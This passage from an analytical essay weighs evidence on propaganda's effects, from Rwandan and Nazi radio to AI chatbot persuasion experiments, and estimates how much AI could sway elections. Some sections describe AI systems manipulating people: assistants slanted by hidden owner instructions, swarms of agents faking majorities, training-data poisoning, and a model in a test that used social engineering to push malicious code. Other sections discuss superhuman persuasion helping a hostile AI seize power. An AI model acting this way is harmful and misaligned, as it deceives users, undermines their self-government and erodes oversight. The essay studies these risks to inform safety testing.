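Votes are the easiest outcome to compare because researchers can divide the change in votes by the change in exposure. The hidden chatbot arguments moved the referendum vote by 1 point and raised exposure by 51 points, or about 2 votes per 100 people reached (confidence interval −3 to 7). The figure is about 5 for Serbian radio and 20 for Coughlin. Everyone in the open-conversation group had the conversation, so its figure of 21 needs no adjustment.

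Coughlin and the open chatbot are not equally powerful, although they look so on this scale. Coughlin's listeners heard him for years and then voted against a president they knew, whereas the chatbot's users answered a question about an obscure policy immediately after the conversation.

Prosecutions do not fit on this scale. A 12 percent increase meant about 47 more defendants in the average Rwandan village, or one inhabitant in a hundred, but nobody knows how many villagers listened, so we cannot express the increase as a share of listeners. Survey averages are ambiguous. If average opinion moves by 13 points out of 100, everybody may have shifted slightly, or one person in eight may have gone from one end of the scale to the other. In either case, we still would not know how many people would take a risk or hurt a neighbour.

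### Control of the channel and trust in the source

Five conditions could explain why some messages had more effect than others: control of the channel, trust in the source, prior attitudes, organised groups ready to act, and credible signals about reward or punishment. All five were probably present in Rwanda in 1994 and in Germany after 1933, so their effects are hard to separate. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations but only about 15 cases. Differences within a single case are therefore better evidence than comparisons between cases.

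There is moderately good evidence that channel control increases a sender's influence. Fox News had less effect in towns whose cable systems offered more channels, and Fox viewers became more moderate when researchers paid them to watch CNN. But a sender can persuade people without a monopoly, as Coughlin and Fox did despite having plenty of competitors. In the Croatian border region, according to DellaVigna and colleagues, local governments owned 70 percent of the local media, and a foreign station still changed votes. Control is not sufficient either, since the Nazis gained votes rapidly while the Weimar government controlled the radio.

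Adena and colleagues got similar estimates for Germany when they controlled for the number of newspapers and cinemas in each district. This makes other media a less likely explanation for their results, but it does not show whether radio had less influence where people had more to read. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), which reviews earlier research, concludes that propaganda is generally poor at creating new attitudes and that autocratic monopolies "may" do better, and the cases here do not support a firmer conclusion.

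Only one experiment directly tested trust in the source, by warning participants that ChatGPT favoured the other party. The warning weakened the chatbot's effect but left most of it in place. In the other cases, trust is hard to distinguish from agreement. Shirikov argues in *Propaganda That Sells* that state media win trust by affirming what people already believe, and that an autocrat with a sympathetic majority can safely ignore informed sceptics. If so, Russian television's success among Ukrainians who trusted it may reflect their prior attitudes rather than a separate effect of trust.

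Distrusted sources can also change behaviour. Croats had good reason to distrust Serbian state radio, but it still influenced them, pushing them away from Serbia. The Fox viewers moved towards the positions of a network they normally avoided. Distrust seems to reduce persuasion and sometimes reverse it.

### Prior attitudes

Prior attitudes have the widest support of the five conditions. In Germany, Adena and colleagues tested three measures of susceptibility against three outcomes: deportations, letters and attacks on synagogues. Seven of the nine combinations gave a significant result in the expected direction, where chance alone would produce about one at most. The measures overlap, so these are not nine independent tests, but the measure based on medieval pogroms also passed a placebo test. In 20 regressions on crime before 1920 and pogroms in the 1920s, medieval pogroms appeared to change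 the effect of the signal only once, and by a very small amount. In Ukraine and Russia, the effect also depended on what people had thought beforehand.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from experiments with authoritarian propaganda. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, presented in April 2026, reanalyzed many such experiments and found that propaganda changed policy views and ratings of a regime's performance about equally across a wide range of audiences. In the chatbot experiments, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot even changed their views the most, partly because they had the most room to change.

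People's actions may depend more on their prior attitudes than their survey answers do. In the British petition experiments, the additional signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. Denouncing or attacking someone is a much bigger step than signing a petition, so it should depend even more on existing hostility. Ukraine fits this explanation less well, because Russian television changed both attitudes and votes mainly among people who already leaned towards Russia.

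### Armed groups and credible threats

Organised groups mattered most when the act required a group. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that radio reception in neighbouring villages led more people to take part in militias than reception in their own villages did. Nearby reception also raised the militias' share of all prosecutions. He could not test whether RTLM had a larger effect where militias were already strong, because he had no measure of their strength before the broadcasts began.

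German radio affected voting, writing to newspapers and denouncing neighbours, none of which requires organisation. VK increased attacks by individuals in nationalist cities, and the LRA fighters who defected mostly did so alone or in pairs. Groups therefore seem to matter for mass violence, but little for actions a person can take alone.

Threats and promises are the least tested of the five conditions, although they are central to the accounts of Rwanda and the LRA. Neither the Rwandan nor the LRA study could separate their effects from those of the insults or emotional appeals broadcast alongside them. The Coughlin and Fox studies show that broadcasts can change votes without threats or promises, but voting is secret and takes little effort.

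A message can also signal power without convincing anyone. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research by Carter and Carter on totalitarian states, where absurd propaganda serves to show the regime's control and discourage opposition. Yang and Zhu argue in *Twisted tongue* that heavy-handed Chinese slogans may show the regime's strength but also give citizens grounds to protest against local officials who don't live up to them.

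### Why the published record may exaggerate

Researchers study famous disasters more than propaganda that failed. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a count of nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945, but his estimate covers only one, and he calls it an open question whether similar broadcasts would have such effects elsewhere. Propagandists add to the problem by advertising their own success. In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said that his party could not have taken power without radio, although the party had no access to radio until that January. Adena and colleagues quote the historian Zimmermann, who thinks such boasts misled later historians.

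Economists rarely study stations that broadcast hatred and changed nothing, so it is a mistake to treat Rwanda as typical of hateful broadcasting. This selection does not necessarily inflate the estimate for a famous case itself. The studies of Nazi radio in March 1933 and of Hitler's speeches found effects much smaller than their reputation suggests.

Separately, published estimates may be too high because significant results are easier to publish. In Rwanda, the confidence interval for the effect of full coverage ran from about 2 to 157 percent more prosecutions. At that level of precision, an estimate below about 59 percent would not have been significant. If the true effect were 27 percent, a study this imprecise would find a significant effect only about one time in six, and those significant estimates would be at least twice the true effect. Nobody knows whether this happened in Rwanda,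 but imprecise, barely significant estimates should be discounted.

Doucouliagos surveyed 4,300 studies on 101 economic questions and found that halving early estimates was among the most accurate ways to correct for thin evidence, which gives a rough idea of how large the discount should be. Halving would reduce Coughlin's persuasion rate from 28 to 14 percent, and the share of participants attributed to RTLM from a tenth to a twentieth. The rule is based on averages across many economic questions, most of them not about persuasion, so it cannot be used to correct any particular study.

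Hölbling and colleagues tested for publication bias in the seven AI studies they combined. They first checked whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, and found evidence that they do (p = 0.018). They then estimated how many studies are missing from the record, and found none. They conclude that the risk of bias is low. With 12 estimates, neither test can establish much, and they also had to leave out four papers whose authors did not supply enough data. There are even fewer radio studies, and their outcomes are more varied, so these tests would be even less informative there.

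Some evidence is less exposed to this bias. Low estimates can get published, at least when the experiment is large. Kalla and Broockman reported an average effect of zero for campaign contact, and Velez and colleagues reported one close to zero for stealth persuasion.

Findings about moderators (factors that make an effect larger or smaller) are weaker than findings about average effects. A researcher who tests ten irrelevant moderators has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95^10). The effective sample can also be smaller than it looks. The Rwandan results on schooling cover 1,065 villages, but the schooling data describe only Yanagizawa-Drott's 128 communes. In the AI studies, Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference by AI model, type of conversation or subject when they tested each alone, yet a statistical model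 with all three accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies. With so few estimates, such a model can fit chance differences almost as well as real ones.

One error may instead make the estimates too low, because the reception design misses nationwide effects. No study measured these effects, so nobody can add them to a discounted local estimate. The estimates in the table therefore probably overstate the influence of living near a transmitter, but they may be too low for the influence of having the station at all.

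### How AI differs from radio

Dialogue should make a message more persuasive to each person it reaches, as it did in the British experiments. But it also makes people harder to reach, because they have to make an effort to take part. DellaVigna and colleagues report that a typical Croatian listened to the radio for about 250 minutes a day, and that most people in the border region left it on all day. They could hear Serbian political content while they worked. A conversation with a chatbot requires the person to write, and few voters reply when a chatbot texts them.

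Lower costs increase the number of senders and messages more than they increase the effect of each message. RTLM needed transmitters and powerful backers, while a small group can now run an open-source model that is as persuasive as some commercial ones. The group still has to get people's attention, which has not become cheaper.

Tailoring did little to make arguments more persuasive in the British experiments, but it could matter more for choosing whom to address. In the invented district described earlier, a sender who could speak only to the sympathisers would gain 50 votes instead of 5. Broadcasters cannot do this, since a Serbian station's signal also reaches Croats. An AI system could if it were able to identify the sympathisers, but no experiment has tested whether selecting the audience this way avoids a backlash.

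Privacy can both strengthen and weaken persuasion. A false claim may survive longer in a private message than on air, because opponents never see it and so cannot answer it. But the user has no audience to impress and, unlike *Musekeweya*'s listeners, cannot learn from neighbours' reactions.

AI should be worse than radio at starting collective violence because its users do not all hear the same message at the same time. In Yanagizawa-Drott's model, a broadcast helps people coordinate because each listener knows that others have heard it too. A chatbot can tell a man that his neighbours are about to act, but he cannot know whether they have received the same message. However, the evidence that radio worked this way in Rwanda is thin, and people who see an AI-written message in a group chat know that others in the group can see it too.

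Competition between many senders should also weaken each of them, as additional cable channels weakened Fox, but only if people hear more than one. Someone who asks one assistant everything has a single source, like a partisan who watches one channel. Choosing a source may also change its influence. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Shen 2025) found in six survey experiments that propaganda affected people differently when they chose it than when researchers imposed it. Most chatbot experiments assign the chatbot, so they may misjudge its effect on people who chose it themselves.

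## Which AI threats the evidence supports

A message can change an election result only if it reaches people, they engage with it, it changes their votes and the change lasts until they vote. A rough estimate of the votes won is therefore:

people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* uses a similar approach, borrowed from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Most chatbot experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

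### A million text messages

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters and 1.7 percent reply, the response rate Tadepalli cites for one campaign. If every reply led to a conversation as persuasive as the open one about basic income, which moved the vote by 21 percentage points, the chatbot would win 3,570 votes:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 = 3,570

That is 0.36 points among the targeted voters. It is close to a maximum, because many replies are short and few people have firm views on basic income.

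Choices between presidential candidates are harder to change. David Rand told Scientific American that chatbots moved Americans by "a couple of percentage points", but that figure is a shift on a preference scale, not the share of votes changed. According to Futurism, the chatbot arguing for Harris changed the vote of one participant in 21, and the one arguing for Trump changed one in 35.

| Subject of the conversation | Effect on people who reply (points) | Effect on all targeted voters (points) | Left after a month (points) |
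|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 21 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| President, arguing for Harris | 4.8 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| President, arguing for Trump | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that 40 percent of the effect remains for basic income and a third for the candidates, in line with earlier experiments.

A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the chatbot for Harris could change it by up to 0.16 points immediately and about 0.05 after a month. Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points in 2020, so this effect would not have reversed the result even if the campaign had texted every voter there. It would have been large enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. To move the presidential vote by a full point, the campaign would need 21 percent of the people it texted to reply if it used the more effective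 chatbot, or 35 percent if it used the other.

Voters are easier to persuade on questions they know little about. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports a double-digit effect on a 100-point scale in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. The estimate excludes people who read the text without replying. The text may win over a few of them and irritate others.

### Are chatbots cheaper than advertising?

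The framework paper's finding that chatbots cost less per persuaded voter than advertising depends heavily on one assumption. In the paper's first experiment, a chatbot and a human advocate's video each raised support for lower college fees by about 13 points immediately and 5 points about a month later. Showing one advertisement on YouTube costs a campaign about 5 cents. If d is the share of the experimental effect that survives outside the experiment, the cost per vote is:

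$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × d) = $1 ÷ d

The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate d. The median answer was 14 percent, which gives a cost of about $7 per vote. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, because campaigns often have little effect and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They applied no discount at all to the chatbots:

| Way of reaching voters | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote | Votes available |
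|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, found through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, if half of American adults saw the advertisement |
| Chatbot, with paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 |
| Advertisement on YouTube | – | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

Advertising becomes cheaper than all three chatbot methods if more than about 2 percent of its experimental effect survives. The chatbot cost estimates are also probably too low, because people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those who came through Meta. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that people may have seen the AI as more neutral in a scientific study than they would elsewhere. But the newer models Chen and colleagues tested were more persuasive than a short video, which would lower the chatbots' cost per vote.

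There is better evidence that chatbots are hard to scale. Even with the reward, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. About the same share of voters answered the texts in the Wisconsin race described by Wisconsin Public Radio. The 57,000 votes would amount to 0.04 percent of the people who saw the advertisement.

### Would persuaded voters persuade others?

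The estimate so far assumes that people who change their votes influence nobody else. In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 22,428 militia participants to RTLM but only 5,958 to reception in their own villages, so the total effect was about 3.8 times the direct effect. The same multiplier would raise the estimate for basic income from 0.36 points to 1.4 and the estimate for Harris from 0.08 points to 0.3.

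But this multiplier probably does not apply to votes, because voters are no safer when others vote the same way, and the secret ballot hides whether they voted with the majority. Even in Rwanda, individual violence showed no significant spillover. For all participants together, the total effect, including spillover, was only about 1.5 times the direct effect.

The multiplier would also require persuaded voters to influence many others. If each one persuades m others, who do the same in turn, the total effect is 1/(1 − m) times the direct effect. A multiplier of 3.8 requires an m of about 0.74, so every four people the chatbot persuaded would have to persuade about three more. That is hard to believe when most of the chatbot's effect on the people it talks to fades within a month.

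Studies that compare whole towns, such as those of Fox News, already include some persuasion among neighbours, so multiplying their results would count that persuasion twice. The chatbot experiments don't include it, so a smaller multiplier might apply to them. A large multiplier is more plausible for public acts such as protests, where each new participant makes it safer for others to join.

### Five scenarios

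The limits on persuasion depend on who is using AI and what they want people to do:

| Scenario | Actor | Steps | Limiting factor | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of cheap content | Foreign governments, campaigns, commercial firms | Generate it, get it seen, change minds | Attention | Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter |
| Campaign chatbots | Parties and outside groups | Text voters, get replies, argue, make the effect last | Few replies | Ordinary campaign contact |
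| Tilted assistant | Its owner, or a government that controls the owner | Change the assistant, wait for openings, avoid notice | Few openings; users can leave | Fox News, or German radio if users cannot leave |
| Faked consensus | Governments, parties, companies | Create accounts, join communities, make a view look common | Acceptance as real people | *Musekeweya*, but only for the effect on norms |
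| AI in organised violence | Governments and armed groups | Identify supporters and victims, promise impunity, recruit | Organisers, weapons and protection from punishment | RTLM |

### More content for the same readers

AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but it does not give people more time to read it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, targeted Americans on Twitter. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, report that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of human staff. But cost and pace do not explain why so few people saw most of the content, and posting ten times as much could mostly reach the same people.

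*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that, for AI persuasion in general, getting people's attention is harder than having a persuasive argument. Producing more content is therefore unlikely, by itself, to change many votes. But the Russian agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

Propagandists may be able to reach people who don't seek out propaganda by getting it into the training data of language models. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant to be picked up by the software that collects this data. False stories could then appear in models' answers to people's questions, but the effect on their votes is unknown.

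### Campaign chatbots in close races

Campaign chatbots can plausibly win votes, but usually too few to change an election's outcome. They are most likely to do so in a very close race or a contest that gets little attention, such as a ballot measure. An opponent with a similar chatbot would cancel out part of the gain.

These campaigns would gain more from getting more voters to reply than from making better arguments. Doubling the response rate adds as many votes as doubling a chatbot's effect on the people who answer, but the response rate has more room to grow because about 98 percent of voters ignore the text, while current models already argue better than expert humans in experiments. A campaign could also use the conversations to find persuadable voters and send canvassers to them, an approach Kalla and Broockman found more effective than ordinary campaigning.

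### An assistant with a political slant

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. Suppose a quarter of voters regularly use one assistant, and its owner gives it hidden instructions like those in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. If the instructions moved these users' votes by 1 point, as the stealth arguments did in the hypothetical referendum, they would move the whole vote by 0.25 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.9. The central estimate is not far below the most optimistic estimate for texting, even though the instructions barely affect each user. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

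The effect would probably be smaller for most political subjects, because they rarely come up. On the researchers' platform, 1.8 percent of conversations were about economic problems, 0.3 percent about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion. Even for basic income, Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60 percent of the stealth group would have taken 11 more weeks without the economics features they added.

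When users ask about a candidate or ballot measure, they give the assistant a chance to influence them, often just before an election, when the effect has little time to fade. As in the pilot study, a slanted answer would probably have more effect than a passing remark.

An owner who wants larger effects risks discovery. Participants rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them in the open conversation, compared with 0.13 when it used the stealth arguments. A slanted assistant therefore threatens close elections, but the threat is limited while users have alternatives and outsiders can test its answers. It would be much greater if a government allowed only one assistant, as the Nazis did with radio.

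### Fake majorities

Schroeder and colleagues' 2025 paper describes "swarms" of AI agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision. Each agent has a lasting identity and memory, and the agents coordinate across platforms while varying what they write. They could join many communities, support each other's posts and make a rare opinion look like a majority view. They could also test different messages and copy whatever worked.

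In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-written articles and centrally managed fake accounts, both of which already exist. They expect people and AI to run operations together before swarms become fully autonomous. People would supply local knowledge and credibility, and AI would translate messages and keep many invented personalities consistent.

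The proposed mechanism is plausible, since people who think others agree with them may act more openly. *Musekeweya* seems to have worked similarly, but its listeners heard real neighbours respond. Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence of what neighbours think, especially once users know that many accounts are fake. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that users may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified sources, which would limit what a swarm could do.

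There is too little evidence to estimate how well coordinated accounts would work at making a view seem common and changing what people say or do. Researchers could test this by showing the accounts to some people, then asking what share of the community they think holds the view the accounts promote and observing whether they speak or act differently from people who didn't see the accounts.

Swarms could also harass journalists or politicians until they left public life. This would not require a large audience, because the victims read messages addressed to them. Studies of persuasion would not measure this harassment, and neither the radio evidence nor the chatbot experiments provide an estimate of how often it would succeed.

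### Where violence is already organised

AI persuasion could do the most harm where armed groups are ready to act and the authorities protect them, as in Rwanda. AI could help such a movement find supporters, tailor accusations to each district and imitate a commander's voice. People might need to believe a false promise of impunity for only a few days, because finding out later that it was false would not undo any killings.

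Schroeder and colleagues' 2026 study examines this danger in Mali and Ethiopia. Many domestic and foreign groups compete for influence in Mali, while the Ethiopian state is better able to organise online campaigns. These campaigns have limited direct reach, because only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. Radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries in a 2024–2025 survey.

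But the people online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose posts are picked up by radio talk shows and in local conversation. False claims could spread offline this way, much as RTLM seems to have worked through local organisers. Corrections posted online might not reach the people who hear those claims offline.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites reports that extremist groups use AI to expand recruitment, but cautions that these examples do not show how effective the influence is. The historical evidence makes it likely that propaganda can increase violence under these conditions, but it does not show that AI would add much to what radio can already do. AI messages alone, with no armed organisation behind them, are unlikely to start mass killing in a peaceful country.

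### The case for superhuman persuasion

Evidence about past media and current models may be a poor guide to much more capable systems. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, considers persuasion one of the most worrying AI abilities. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) defines superhuman persuasion as being clearly better than the best humans in several important respects. Its examples are an AI much better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, rather than a machine that hypnotises people. Persuasion this strong could help a hostile AI take power, or spread false beliefs at a dangerous time.

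Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI persuasion has had little effect in the real world so far. One sign is that businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other office-based businesses, while software companies have adopted them faster. But Linch says experiments may understate what the models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can test. GPT-4o's written arguments reached about the 78th percentile of human commenters when contractors rated them, but the AI accounts in the Zurich test on Reddit reached the 98th.

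This comparison is weak because one figure measures how persuasive arguments seemed and the other measures how often users awarded a delta. The framework paper notes that perceived and actual persuasiveness are rarely correlated. The human commenters on Reddit were also not a fair control group. Linch's broader point still holds, since a malicious user would not follow research ethics.

Average effects on voters also say little about attempts to influence a few powerful people. Someone planning a coup needs certain generals, and a hacker may need only one employee. If each of 100 people with the necessary access had an independent 1 percent chance of giving in, the chance of at least one success would be:

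1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

In practice, attempts to persuade different people would not be independent, because one person might warn the others. AISI reports that a model in a cybersecurity test used social engineering to try to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. This shows that a model can choose persuasion as a means to an end, but it doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed. Studies of mass propaganda cannot rule out the threat from this kind of targeted persuasion.

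### Trust built over years

AI persuasion may also look more like advice than argument. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reason to trust an AI persuader, and that they are wrong to imagine it as a salesman. Someone whose assistant has been right about tax and medicine for years may not check what it says about an election. RTLM and Fox News offered their audiences no comparable help with daily life.

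Long relationships with AI companions could increase this trust. The framework paper predicts that chatbots will become more persuasive as users grow attached to them, but its experiments covered only single conversations. Velez and colleagues found a larger effect among people who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 among others), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Those participants had used the chatbot for only weeks. Coughlin's loyal audience is a closer precedent for a long relationship, but he could not answer each listener or remember their problems. The evidence therefore doesn't show how persuasive a companion could be.

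An AI could also gain influence without deceiving anyone. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) compares such an AI to Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful in the US Senate by arranging trades among its 203 committee seats. Senators got seats they wanted, and Johnson gained influence over them. An AI with data on what millions of people want could find many more such deals. Each person might benefit while the system's owner, or the system itself, gained more power than anyone wanted.

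Competition between AIs could limit this by giving people better offers, as Binder acknowledges, unless a small early advantage grew into a monopoly. Past propaganda is a poor test of the argument because people would be accepting a service rather than resisting a message.

There are also reasons to doubt that superhuman persuasion is close. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a slight advantage could be enough for someone who controls a widely used AI. But Linch, who wrote it, now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. Linch's reason is that persuading others has long helped humans to reproduce. If evolution has already made people good at it, AI may have less room to improve on them than it does in mathematics.

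### Which limits would remain

A more capable system could remove some of the limits on past propaganda, but not all of them:

| Limit | Could a more capable AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| Skilled persuaders are scarce | Yes, and for text conversations it largely has |
| The effect fades | Perhaps, through repeated contact |
| People ignore political messages | Partly, if they already use the assistant for other things |
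| People distrust hostile senders | Partly, by hiding who is behind the message |
| People have limited time | No |
| Rivals answer | No, while they have similar systems and access to the same people |
| People know some facts at first hand | No, though it could change how they interpret them |
| Threats and rewards need somebody to carry them out | No, unless the AI gains that power itself |

AI would change persuasion most if persuaders no longer had to seek people's attention. Someone who lets an assistant choose their news, answer their messages and recommend whom to trust gives the assistant's owner many chances to influence them. A stranger's chatbot with better arguments would have much less effect if people still deleted its first text message.

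If two rival parties had equally persuasive chatbots and equal access to voters, some of their gains would cancel out, even if the chatbots were superhuman. This limit on mass persuasion disappears when one side controls access to the audience. Control of widely used assistants therefore matters more for elections than which campaign has the most persuasive model.

### What safety tests measure

AI companies have mostly tested whether a model can persuade someone who is already paying attention. In 2024 OpenAI rated political persuasion by its o1 model a medium risk, based mainly on how persuasive people judged its messages to be. The framework paper criticises this method because perceived persuasiveness poorly predicts whether people change their minds. Anthropic's 2024 test was better in this respect because it asked people for their views before and after they read an argument.

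*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is further removed from real voters because it uses another AI model, o4-mini, as the voter. Nearly all the models it tested persuaded the simulated voter more than half the time. The test measures how often persuasion succeeds and how far the simulated voter's opinion moves, but not how many people would have such a conversation. A change in o4-mini's answers is also weak evidence about how a person would vote.

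AI companies differ on whether to include persuasion in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess. The code's definition covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

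A test of persuasiveness alone cannot establish the risk to a large population. Velez and colleagues recommend also measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. Before releasing a model, a company could adapt their method of predicting openings for persuasion by replaying a sample of its users' conversations with the chatbot instructed to argue an assigned side, then counting how often it did. The company could repeat the test with political questions from the weeks before an election.
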